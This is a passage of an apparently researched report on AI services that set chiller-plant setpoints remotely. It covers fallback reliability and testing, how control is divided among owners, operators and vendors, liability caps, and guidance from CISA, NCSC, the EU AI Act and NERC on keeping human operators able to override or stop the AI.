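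The remote service copes better with hardware faults, because a cloud provider has spare machines and a hotel may have only one gateway. If the example plant lost its on-site computer and a replacement took three days, the 20 kW of lost savings would add up to an extra 1,440 kWh, about five times as much as during the 14.5-hour AWS outage. A spare computer with a current copy of the model and its configuration would shorten the wait to perhaps an hour. The fallback and the final checks should run on different hardware from the model, or one failed power supply could stop all three.

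On-site hosting also prevents a single cloud outage from sending hundreds of plants back to their local rules at once. But an automatic update that failed on every gateway overnight would have the same effect.

### Updates and the vendor's control

A vendor that can install a new model on the on-site computer whenever it likes has nearly as much power over the plant as one that runs the model remotely. It would use that power through occasional software updates instead of commands every five minutes. An attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could also send a harmful update to every site.

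Forge Cognition shows that a vendor can also limit which control modes its customers use. According to the announcement, the product has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and operators set the level of control. But Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that Honeywell has not opened the autonomous mode and expects to keep people in the loop for probably two to three years before letting customers decide for themselves. This caution is sensible for such a new product.

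A site gains more independence if it controls when updates take effect. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, proposes a sequence for a split design. The developers train and test the model in simulation, then try it on a physical test rig. Next, it runs in shadow mode at the real data center. A compact version then starts sending commands through the BMS, in stages. A site could also run each later update in shadow mode first and keep the previous version ready to restore. The hotel system makes this easier because its developers never reuse a version label, so staff can tell exactly which version is running.

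Nightly learning doesn't fit this routine, because a site that replaces its model every night can't shadow test each version for two weeks first. The site has to either rely on automatic tests or let the model learn every night but release a new version only once a month.

A site also cannot refuse the vendor's updates forever, because old software accumulates known security holes and a vendor may support only its recent versions. The site can delay ordinary updates until they pass a shadow test, with a faster process for urgent security fixes. That is probably the most independence it can get without taking over the power to change the model.

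## Keeping the fallback in working order

The sequence of operations usually takes over when the model fails, whether the model runs in the cloud or in the building. A reliable service may go a year without failing, and in that time the sequence can stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken fallback has no effect until the plant needs it.

The cloud service uses the same pumps, valves and local control loops as the fallback every day, so a fault in one of them has a fair chance of showing up. The watchdog, the switch that returns control, the fallback rules and any sensors that only those rules read are not used daily.

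### How an unused fallback decays

The local rules go out of date when somebody changes the plant and updates only the service. Suppose engineers replace one of the example plant's 0.8 MW chillers with a 0.6 MW machine and enter the new figure only in the service's configuration. The old rules still run a single chiller until the load reaches 0.75 MW. If they take over at a load of 0.7 MW with only the smaller chiller running, the water warms by about 0.9 K an hour. The rules would correct this if they responded to water temperature as well as load.

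Sensor and control faults are common in buildings and can last a long time. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyzed fault reports from more than 57,000 air handlers and room-level air units. On any given day, 40% of the air handlers had at least one reported fault. At least a fifth of the air handlers had a faulty supply-air temperature sensor at some point, and those units reported the fault on at least a fifth of days.

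These figures don't give a fault rate for a chiller plant, because they leave out chillers, pumps and cooling towers and may include false alarms. But fault-detection software had already reported these problems, so detecting a fault doesn't guarantee a repair. Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities*, found room for improvement in almost all of the 151 US buildings they analyzed, but the owners of only 69 acted on any of the findings.

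A learned controller can also work around a sensor fault that the old rules can't handle, as BCOOLER did with the 2°F mismatch at one Trane site. Suppose a plant's chiller sensors read 2°F too low. The service would learn to set the chillers to 43°F to get supply water at 45°F. If rules with a fixed setpoint of 45°F then took over, they would produce water at 47°F, which is above the limit.

Forgotten overrides are another problem. Cx Associates (2014) describes a chiller plant where an operator had switched a motor drive from "Auto" to "Hand" to deal with a problem. The motor then ran at constant speed, possibly for months, and the plant lost its former efficiency. The article suggests an alarm for equipment left in Hand. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a site where a power outage cleared forgotten overrides. The load on the chillers then fell by 6%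 and the buildings' energy consumption by 8% to 25%, after adjustment for the weather. This is one vendor's account of one site, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

Some overrides have no effect until the service stops. In the BACnet arrangement described earlier, the service writes at level 10 and the local rules write at level 16. If somebody leaves an entry at level 12, the service overrides it while in control. When the service releases control, the plant follows the forgotten entry instead of the local rules.

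The service may also leave the plant in a state the rules have never started from. BCOOLER sometimes ran the condenser water colder than the old rules did. Some chillers shut down if they start with condenser water that is too cold, and rules that always kept it warmer may not include steps to prevent this.

Staff lose practice too, and CISA warns that they may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. A week later, some took a refresher of about half an hour. When all the students repeated the task the following week, those who had taken a refresher made fewer mistakes, and hands-on practice helped most. Results from students on a simulator are only a rough guide to how experienced operators would perform, but *Factors Influencing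 Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, also found that short refreshers help people retain complex skills. *What should I do now?* reports promising results from two small field studies in the chemical industry. A fallback test can serve as a refresher if operators carry it out themselves.

### The chance that the fallback is already broken

Engineers who design safety systems use a simple approximation for faults that stay hidden until a test or an emergency. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives it as

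$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the fallback doesn't work when the plant needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a formula for the average PFD by assuming a constant fault rate $\lambda$ and tests at intervals of $T$ that leave the system as good as new. The chance of a hidden fault is zero just after a test and rises to about $\lambda T$ just before the next one, so the average is about $\lambda T/2$.

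To illustrate how much the test interval matters, suppose the fallback develops one fault every ten years, an invented rate. With yearly tests, it has a 5% chance of being broken at a random moment. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%, and using the fallback every second day reduces it to about 0.03%.

The approximation works only when $\lambda T$ is small. Over ten years without a test, the product is 1 and the formula gives 50%. The exact average is

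$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T} \approx 37\%$$

By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the fallback is broken has reached 63%.

Tests also have to be much more frequent than real outages. If the connection fails every month and the plant tests its fallback once a year, nearly every fault will first show up during an outage. At 0.1 faults a year, the fallback would then fail during a real outage about once a decade, almost as often as with no tests at all.

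The formula leaves out faults that the test can't reveal. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, consider it too optimistic for many applications to assume that a test reveals everything, because deliberately upsetting a process may be impractical or dangerous. Suppose half of the fallback's faults appear only at high load, and the site tests it at high load only once a year. With monthly tests in mild weather, the average chance of a hidden fault is

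$$\frac{0.05 \times \frac{1}{12}}{2} + \frac{0.05 \times 1}{2} \approx 2.7\%$$

Daily tests in mild weather would still leave about 2.5%. One extra test on a hot day would help more than dozens in spring.

It also leaves out faults that disable both controllers. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety system that needs any two of its three identical components to work. If all three components share 10% of their faults, those faults account for about 87% of the system's chance of failure. In a chiller plant, the service and the local rules may depend on the same supply sensor, BMS or power supply. If one in 20 losses of remote control comes from a fault that also stops the rules, the fallback will fail at least 5% of the times it is needed, however often the site tests it. Separate hardware would reduce this figure.

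Repairs add downtime. If a repair takes a month, a fallback with 0.1 faults a year is under repair about 0.8% of the time. That is twice the 0.4% for hidden faults under monthly tests, although staff know when the fallback is under repair and can prepare to run the plant by hand.

The assumption of a constant fault rate fits a relay better than it fits software. Software doesn't wear out, but it can stop working properly when somebody changes it or the equipment around it. The site should therefore test the fallback at regular intervals and after every significant change to the plant, the BMS or the service.

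### What regular use costs

The Trane trials used the fallback far more often than a working plant would need to. Control alternated daily, so the retuned local rules ran for about 45 days at each site, and a fault in them could stay hidden for only about a day. The trials alternated control to measure savings, though, and a plant that kept doing so would lose half the benefit of the service.

The table shows the cost for the example plant, where the service saves 20 kW, about a tenth of the plant's electricity. The figures assume that 0.1 faults occur a year and that each day on the local rules reveals every fault.

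| Days on the local rules | Share of saving given up | Extra electricity a year | Average chance of a broken fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.3% | 480 kWh | 5% |
| One in 30 | 3.3% | 5,840 kWh | 0.4% |
| One in 7 | 14% | 25,000 kWh | 0.1% |
| Every second day | 50% | 87,600 kWh | 0.03% |

Testing the fallback one day in 30 reduces a 10% saving to about 9.7%. At an assumed price of $0.10 per kWh, this costs about $580 a year, compared with about $50 for one test day a year. If the plant needs its fallback once a year, the extra tests lower the yearly chance of a fallback failure by about 4.6 percentage points. Not counting staff time, they pay for themselves if a failure would cost more than about $12,000. A data center that overheats could easily lose more than that, but a small office might not.

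Using the fallback every second day instead of one day in 30 costs another $8,200 a year and lowers the chance of failure by only about 0.4 percentage points. A failure would have to cost about $2 million to justify the extra use. For most plants, roughly monthly use seems a sensible starting point, with extra tests after changes.

Fallback days also provide a current baseline for energy use. Operators can compare them with days of similar weather and load under the cloud service to see whether the service still saves energy. This helps them detect commands that waste energy without breaking a limit.

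BCOOLER saved a smaller percentage in hot weather and at high load, so running the fallback on a hot day would probably lose less of the saving than the table suggests. It would also test the rules when cooling demand is highest. But a failure on a hot day leaves less time to respond, so the site should first test the fallback in mild weather and have staff present for the hot-day test.

### What a useful test covers

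If an operator turns off AI control at the BMS, the test does not check the watchdog. A fuller test starts with a simulated failure and ends when the service is back in control. The table gives a possible version for the example plant, with a 15-minute timeout and a water temperature limit of 9°C.

| Stage | What the staff do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Disconnect the service's network link | The watchdog runs out after 15 minutes and an alarm reaches the person on duty |
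| Transfer | Check every setting that the service controls | All the settings follow the local rules, with no sudden jumps or needless chiller starts |
| Steady running | Leave the rules in control at high load | The rules start the second chiller when needed, and the water stays at or below 9°C |
| Return | Reconnect the link | The site discards old commands, and the service reads the plant's current state before it takes over |

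Disconnecting the link tests only one kind of failure. Staff could also stop the program that computes setpoints but leave the heartbeat running. An expired command should then trigger the fallback even though the watchdog doesn't.

The steady-running stage needs several hours. A one-hour test could pass mainly because the service had left the plant in a good state. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each changeover because of this carry-over. The two-hour timer on chiller starts is another reason for a longer test.

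Staff need a way to end the test if the rules fail. Before it starts, they should agree on a water temperature at which they will end it, and make sure they can start the chillers and pumps by hand. They should also list the overrides before and after the test, because an override that somebody sets during it and forgets to release could disable the fallback.

Between full tests, the site can keep calculating the sequence of operations in the background. An output that never changes may mean that a sensor has frozen or the program has stopped. This doesn't test whether the switch works or whether the rules can keep the plant running through a hot afternoon.

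NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends regularly testing the plan for isolating a site from outside networks, but doesn't set an interval. In the Trane trials, the local rules met the measurement limits during steady running about as often as BCOOLER did. The daily changeovers were planned, however, so they are not evidence that the plants would have detected a lost connection.

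A site can eventually replace the invented fault rate with one calculated from its own test records. If 24 monthly tests find three faults, the rate is about 1.5 a year. The fallback is then broken about 6% of the time, even with monthly tests. At that rate, finding out why the faults keep occurring is probably more useful than testing more often.

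## Who has authority over the plant

A working fallback is no use if nobody on duty has permission to switch to it. Five parties may have some control over a plant with a remote service: the owner, the site operator (the staff or contractor who run the plant each day), the BMS supplier, the AI vendor, and the cloud provider that hosts the vendor's software. Authority over the plant consists of five powers:

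1. Enabling or stopping remote control.
2. Setting the limits that commands and measurements must respect.
3. Issuing commands.
4. Changing the model or the local rules.
5. Answering for the result, which includes paying for damage and explaining it to tenants, insurers or a regulator.

### A typical division of the powers

The table combines features of the Trane trials with common commercial practice. Real contracts differ.

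| Party | Enable or stop | Set limits | Issue commands | Change model or rules | Answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Can end the contract | Approves them | No | Approves new local rules | To tenants and customers, for almost everything |
| Site operator | Uses the daily switch | Knows them best, changes some | Can override any setpoint | Rarely | To the owner |
| BMS supplier | Can often lock the service out | Enters them in the BMS | No | Changes the local rules | For its own faulty work |
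| AI vendor | Can stop sending commands | Keeps the service's copy | Sends the setpoints | Retrains and updates the model | To the owner, usually up to a cap |
| Cloud provider | Can cause or order a stop | No | No | No | To the vendor, usually up to a cap |

The AI vendor issues nearly all the commands, but the owner is accountable for most of the result. The cloud provider has no right to run the plant, but remote control can stop if the provider has an outage or suspends the vendor's account over an unpaid bill.

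In 2018, one group of companies owned and ran Google's data centers and developed and hosted the AI, so a dispute over a bad command would have stayed inside the group. An ordinary customer buys the same functions from several companies and may have no contract with the one that hosts the model.

### Where contracts leave gaps

Contracts are more likely to cover stopping the service than restarting it. Suppose a night operator stops remote control because the water is warming. In the morning, the vendor's staff check their data, find nothing wrong and turn remote control back on. If the contract doesn't say who may restart the service and on what evidence, nobody has broken it. The Trane trials avoided this problem by letting only Trane turn AI control back on after a manual stop.

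Authority over limits is harder to assign because the service and the BMS each hold a copy of them. The people who know the right values, usually the facility managers, may not have access to either copy. A contract can solve this by naming one person to approve every change and requiring the vendor and the BMS supplier to confirm that their copies match.

Authority to change the control software is often split between two companies that have no obligations to each other. The AI vendor may retrain its model every night, and the building management system (BMS) supplier may edit the sequence of operations during a service visit. Either change can cause problems in the other company's software. If both companies have contracts only with the owner, the owner has to require each to notify the other of changes.

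A software supplier's duty to report faults may also be too narrow. Suppliers commonly promise to disclose security holes, but that promise does not cover a model that chooses bad setpoints in humid weather. CISA and its partner agencies therefore advise owners to ask suppliers to notify them as well of any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

### Liability caps

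Standard cloud terms leave most of the risk with the customer. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) public customer agreement caps the company's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Google Cloud's terms bar uses in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe property damage. The AI vendor is the customer under these terms, so the plant's owner can't claim under them. The owner of a hospital's cooling plant should ask whether the vendor's hosting terms allow the service.

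Suppose the AI vendor has a similar cap in its own contract and earns 30% of the savings. In the example plant, a saving of 20 kW is worth $17,520 a year at $0.10 per kWh, so the vendor's annual fee is $5,256. If a bad command causes a loss of $500,000, the cap limits the vendor's payment to about 1% of it.

The cap also affects which limits each side prefers. Suppose a looser temperature limit would save another 2 kW but raise the yearly chance of the $500,000 loss by half a percentage point.

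| Yearly effect of the looser limit | AI vendor | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the extra saving | $526 | $1,226 |
| Share of the extra expected loss | $29 | $2,471 |
| Net | Gains $497 | Loses $1,245 |

These amounts are invented, but an honest vendor could face the same incentive. The owner should therefore approve the limits, even if the vendor understands the model better. Removing the cap would align their interests, but the vendor would probably want a higher fee. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of paying $500,000 would cost it an average of $2,500 a year, nearly half of what it earns. Courts may refuse to enforce a cap in cases such as injury or gross negligence, and the rules differ between countries.

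Before anyone pays, the parties have to establish whose command caused the damage. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under a different identity from other machines and users. In a BACnet building, the log should show whether the service, an operator or the local rules wrote the setpoint in force. The site needs its own copy of the log because the vendor would be a party to the dispute.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

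Four recommendations from the nine agencies bear directly on these powers.

The first is a failsafe that returns any process using AI to traditional automation or manual control. The wording allows either, so a site without a sequence of operations could rely on its staff. That would be reasonable if the plant takes hours to warm, but risky if it warms in minutes.

CISA also advises owners to specify the conditions for turning AI features on or off and to give the operator control over this. A switch that only the vendor can reach, or that the operator needs the vendor's consent to use, would not meet that advice.

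The recommendation to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is the hardest to reconcile with remote setpoints, because nobody approves each five-minute command. But the agencies don't recommend a ban. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person gets involved. The same idea could apply to a chiller plant's setpoints. Small changes within a narrow range could go ahead automatically, while stopping a chiller or widening the range would need an operator's approval.

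The agencies' strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can fabricate plausible but false information. The agencies define safety as physical safety, so their advice would rule out letting a model decide whether a chiller can restart after its freeze protection has stopped it, but not letting it propose a water temperature while independent interlocks protect the chiller.

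On the fifth power, the agencies say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise owners to define everyone's role in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, but give no numbers, so an owner could follow the guidance fully and still set a threshold that is much too loose.

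The guidance is voluntary. It is written for owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so its technical advice fits an office tower's cooling plant even if the tower isn't critical infrastructure.

### The UK-led principles of January 2026

Britain's NCSC followed its 2024 advice on cloud-hosted supervisory systems with broader principles for connections to plants, written with agencies from six other countries. NCSC wants each connection to have a written business case that names a senior person accountable for the risk. The business case should also state whether the connection will make the plant depend on outside services, because that would make the plant harder to isolate in an emergency.

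Owners should then ask what would happen if the link failed, whether a business system failure could stop the plant, and whether staff could continue by hand under a clear and tested procedure. A sequence of operations that takes over automatically can handle the loss of the link, but staff still need a manual procedure in case the BMS fails at the same time.

To separate duties, NCSC says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe the plant but have no direct control over it. The usual design of a remote service conflicts with this principle, since a service like BCOOLER both analyzes the plant and commands it. A site can come closer to the principle by letting the service write proposed setpoints only to a holding area on a gateway. A program that the owner controls would then read each setpoint, apply the admission check and issue the command. This would formally return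 the power to issue commands to the site, with little added delay.

NCSC also recommends enabling connections only when somebody needs them. This suits the vendor's engineers, who may need to log in twice a year, but not a service that sends a command every five minutes. The site should give the two uses separate accounts. It can then keep the engineers' account off most of the time, and disable it during an incident while the service keeps sending setpoints.

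If a supplier is hacked, a well-designed site can disconnect that supplier and keep its other connections. The contract has to allow for the disconnection. NCSC gives the example of a supplier switching from remote support to in-person visits. If the owner has paid only for remote support, the supplier may not be obliged to visit.

NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". They are particularly important for essential services, but neither they nor the nine agencies' guidance gives an operator legal rights against a vendor, so those rights have to come from the contract.

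### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most cooling services will probably fall outside its strictest rules. Article 14 requires AI that counts as "high-risk" to be designed so that people can understand and override its output, and stop the system. If a cooling service did count as high-risk, the law would guarantee the plant's owner some of the powers that owners otherwise have to negotiate.

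One high-risk category covers safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out when a system belongs there:

- It directly protects the infrastructure against risks of physical harm to people or damage to property.
- It works in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data center services.
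- A member state has designated the organization using it as a critical entity under a separate EU law on resilience.

All three conditions have to hold. AI that only improves efficiency or lowers costs fails the first, which probably excludes a service meant to save electricity. A university's chiller plant fails the second, even if the same software would qualify elsewhere.

The first condition is less clear for a service that acts on the plant directly. On its page *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a traffic system that only provides insights. It also excludes AI that optimizes an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A cooling service acts directly, like the traffic-light AI, but the plant usually has separate interlocks, much as the grid has separate safety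 systems. The interlocks seem to matter more, because under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

The fallback may therefore affect a service's legal status as well as the plant's safety. A service that sends setpoints to a plant with interlocks and a complete sequence of operations has a good case for exclusion. The case is much weaker for offsite logic that is a data center's only defense against heat damage, even if the vendor sells it as energy optimization.

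Loss of service alone does not bring a failure under this part of the Act, because the draft distinguishes availability from physical integrity. If the servers in a warm room shut themselves down before the heat damages them, thousands of customers may lose their websites, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. The outage that a data center's operator fears most may therefore not be covered.

The third condition is hard to apply because a vendor may not know whether its customer is a critical entity. According to the Commission, the customer doesn't have to disclose this and can instead require in the purchase contract that the product meet the high-risk requirements. Owners that aren't critical entities can require the same.

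None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

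The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only optimizes performance avoids the high-risk duties if its failure poses no health or safety risk. An owner therefore has to consider both what the vendor designed the service to do and what happens when it fails. The amendment leaves the safety of AI inside machinery to the machinery rules.

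Services already in use may be exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in use before December 2, 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The word "design" suggests that nightly retraining wouldn't count as a significant change, though this is arguable. Replacing the small networks of a service like BCOOLER with a language-model agent probably would count.

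The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed in July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final guidelines won't be law, but national authorities will use them as a starting point.

### Grid rules in North America and Lithuania

Electricity regulators have gone further, because a fault at one plant can affect a whole network. Their rules restrict remote control in two other ways, though they don't normally cover a data center's chillers.

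In North America, grid owners and operators must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The standards protect devices whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. NERC disregards redundancy in the affected equipment when it applies this test, so a spare generator would not exempt a plant's control system. The EU draft, by contrast, counts a backup in the system's favor.

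NERC wrote these standards for equipment in places that the utility controls, with a defined physical and electronic boundary. It is difficult for a utility to show that a control program meets these conditions when a cloud provider moves it between machines in several buildings. Since January 2024, the standards have given utilities a clearer way to store protected information in the cloud, but real-time control is much harder to fit into them. NERC began a project in 2023 to write rules for cloud services.

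In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to bar companies from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kW. The law applied to new plants from May 1, 2025, and gave existing ones another year to comply. It restricts the ability to send commands, regardless of who the contract allows to send them. CISA also warns that foreign vendors' governments may order them to act against a customer's interests.

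Banning vendors by country is easy to apply but imprecise. It doesn't protect against a careless vendor from a friendly country or an attacker who breaks into that vendor's systems. It also doesn't limit which commands a permitted vendor may send, so the plant still needs its own checks.

### Whether operators are "always in control"

Gamble and Gao wrote that Google's data center operators were "always in control" because they could leave AI control at any time. The claim has a good basis in Google's safeguards, including limits that the operators set and a fallback to the on-site rules. An operator who distrusted a command could leave AI control without getting the model to change the command or waiting for a vendor.

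These facts concern formal authority, the rights that the contract and the software give a person. An operator can have all of those rights and still have very little practical authority, which is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and act before the plant is harmed.

Commands arrive so often that operators would struggle to review them. A service like BCOOLER sends a set of 12 settings 288 times a day. Reviewing each set for two minutes would take an operator 9.6 hours a day. Operators are unlikely to keep this up, since Google's operators had already found it too much effort to vet the earlier system's recommendations.

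Defenders of automatic control can reply that nobody reviews each movement of a PID loop either. The operators decide in advance what the automation may do and step in when something unusual happens. This works if the limits are good and there is time to step in. The table shows whether there is enough time in the example plant, where an alarm sounds after the water warms by 1 K and the servers are at risk after 5 K. The response times are invented, except for the eight minutes that the local rules take in the earlier Simplex example.

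| Minutes needed | All cooling lost, day | All cooling lost, night | 10% shortfall, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water warms by 1 K | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Someone sees the alarm and decides | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| They switch to the local rules | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The local rules stop the warming | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 37 | 100 |
| Time available | 35 | 35 | 350 |

The operator has the same switch and the same right to use it in all three cases, but acts too late in the second. An earlier alarm would help a little. An automatic return to the local rules would help more, because it removes the 20-minute wait. The operator would then exercise authority by choosing the trigger beforehand.

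Operators take longer to decide when they can't see the AI's reasoning, and neural networks like BCOOLER's output numbers without explaining them. Gamble and Gao quote a Google operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. But an operator who sees unusually cold water for the first time can't easily tell whether the AI has found a better strategy or a sensor is faulty. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants.

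An operator may not need to know the AI's reasons to decide when to switch to local control. The service could show its predictions, such as a supply temperature of 44.2°F and a power draw of 410 kW within 15 minutes. If the measurements repeatedly differ from the predictions, the operator has grounds to switch. This check is weaker against a bad sensor, because the prediction and the measurement can both depend on it. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI output with other sensors and their own senses.

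Operators may also hesitate to use the switch because it gives up energy savings. In the example plant, an hour on the local rules wastes only about $2 of electricity, but a site with 50 times the cooling load would waste about $100 an hour, or $2,400 a day, if the waste grew in proportion. Fear of blame is probably a stronger deterrent than either amount, because energy wasted by an unnecessary switch appears in the monthly report under the operator's name, while leaving a doubtful service running usually has no consequences for the operator.

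An owner can make operators more willing to stop the AI by promising that nobody has to justify a stop and by leaving the hours without AI control out of the energy targets. A vendor that earns a share of the savings may want a minimum number of operating hours. The owner should refuse any minimum that counts precautionary stops against the site. Gamble and Gao don't report how often Google's operators left AI control or what happened when they did, so we can't tell from their account whether the operators felt free to use the switch.

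Operators who never run the plant themselves lose the skill to do so. Regularly running it for a day on the local rules can partly prevent this. It also makes switching off the cloud control a familiar procedure, so an operator can do it at night without implying that the vendor is at fault.

The claim that operators are always in control accurately describes their formal authority at Google in 2018. In practice, operators can control the limits, the triggers and the response to slow faults, but not every command or the response to a fast fault at night. At a plant with several suppliers, even formal authority depends on the contracts. An owner can measure operators' practical control by asking whoever is on duty, without warning and in mild weather, to return the plant to its local rules, and timing how long it takes.
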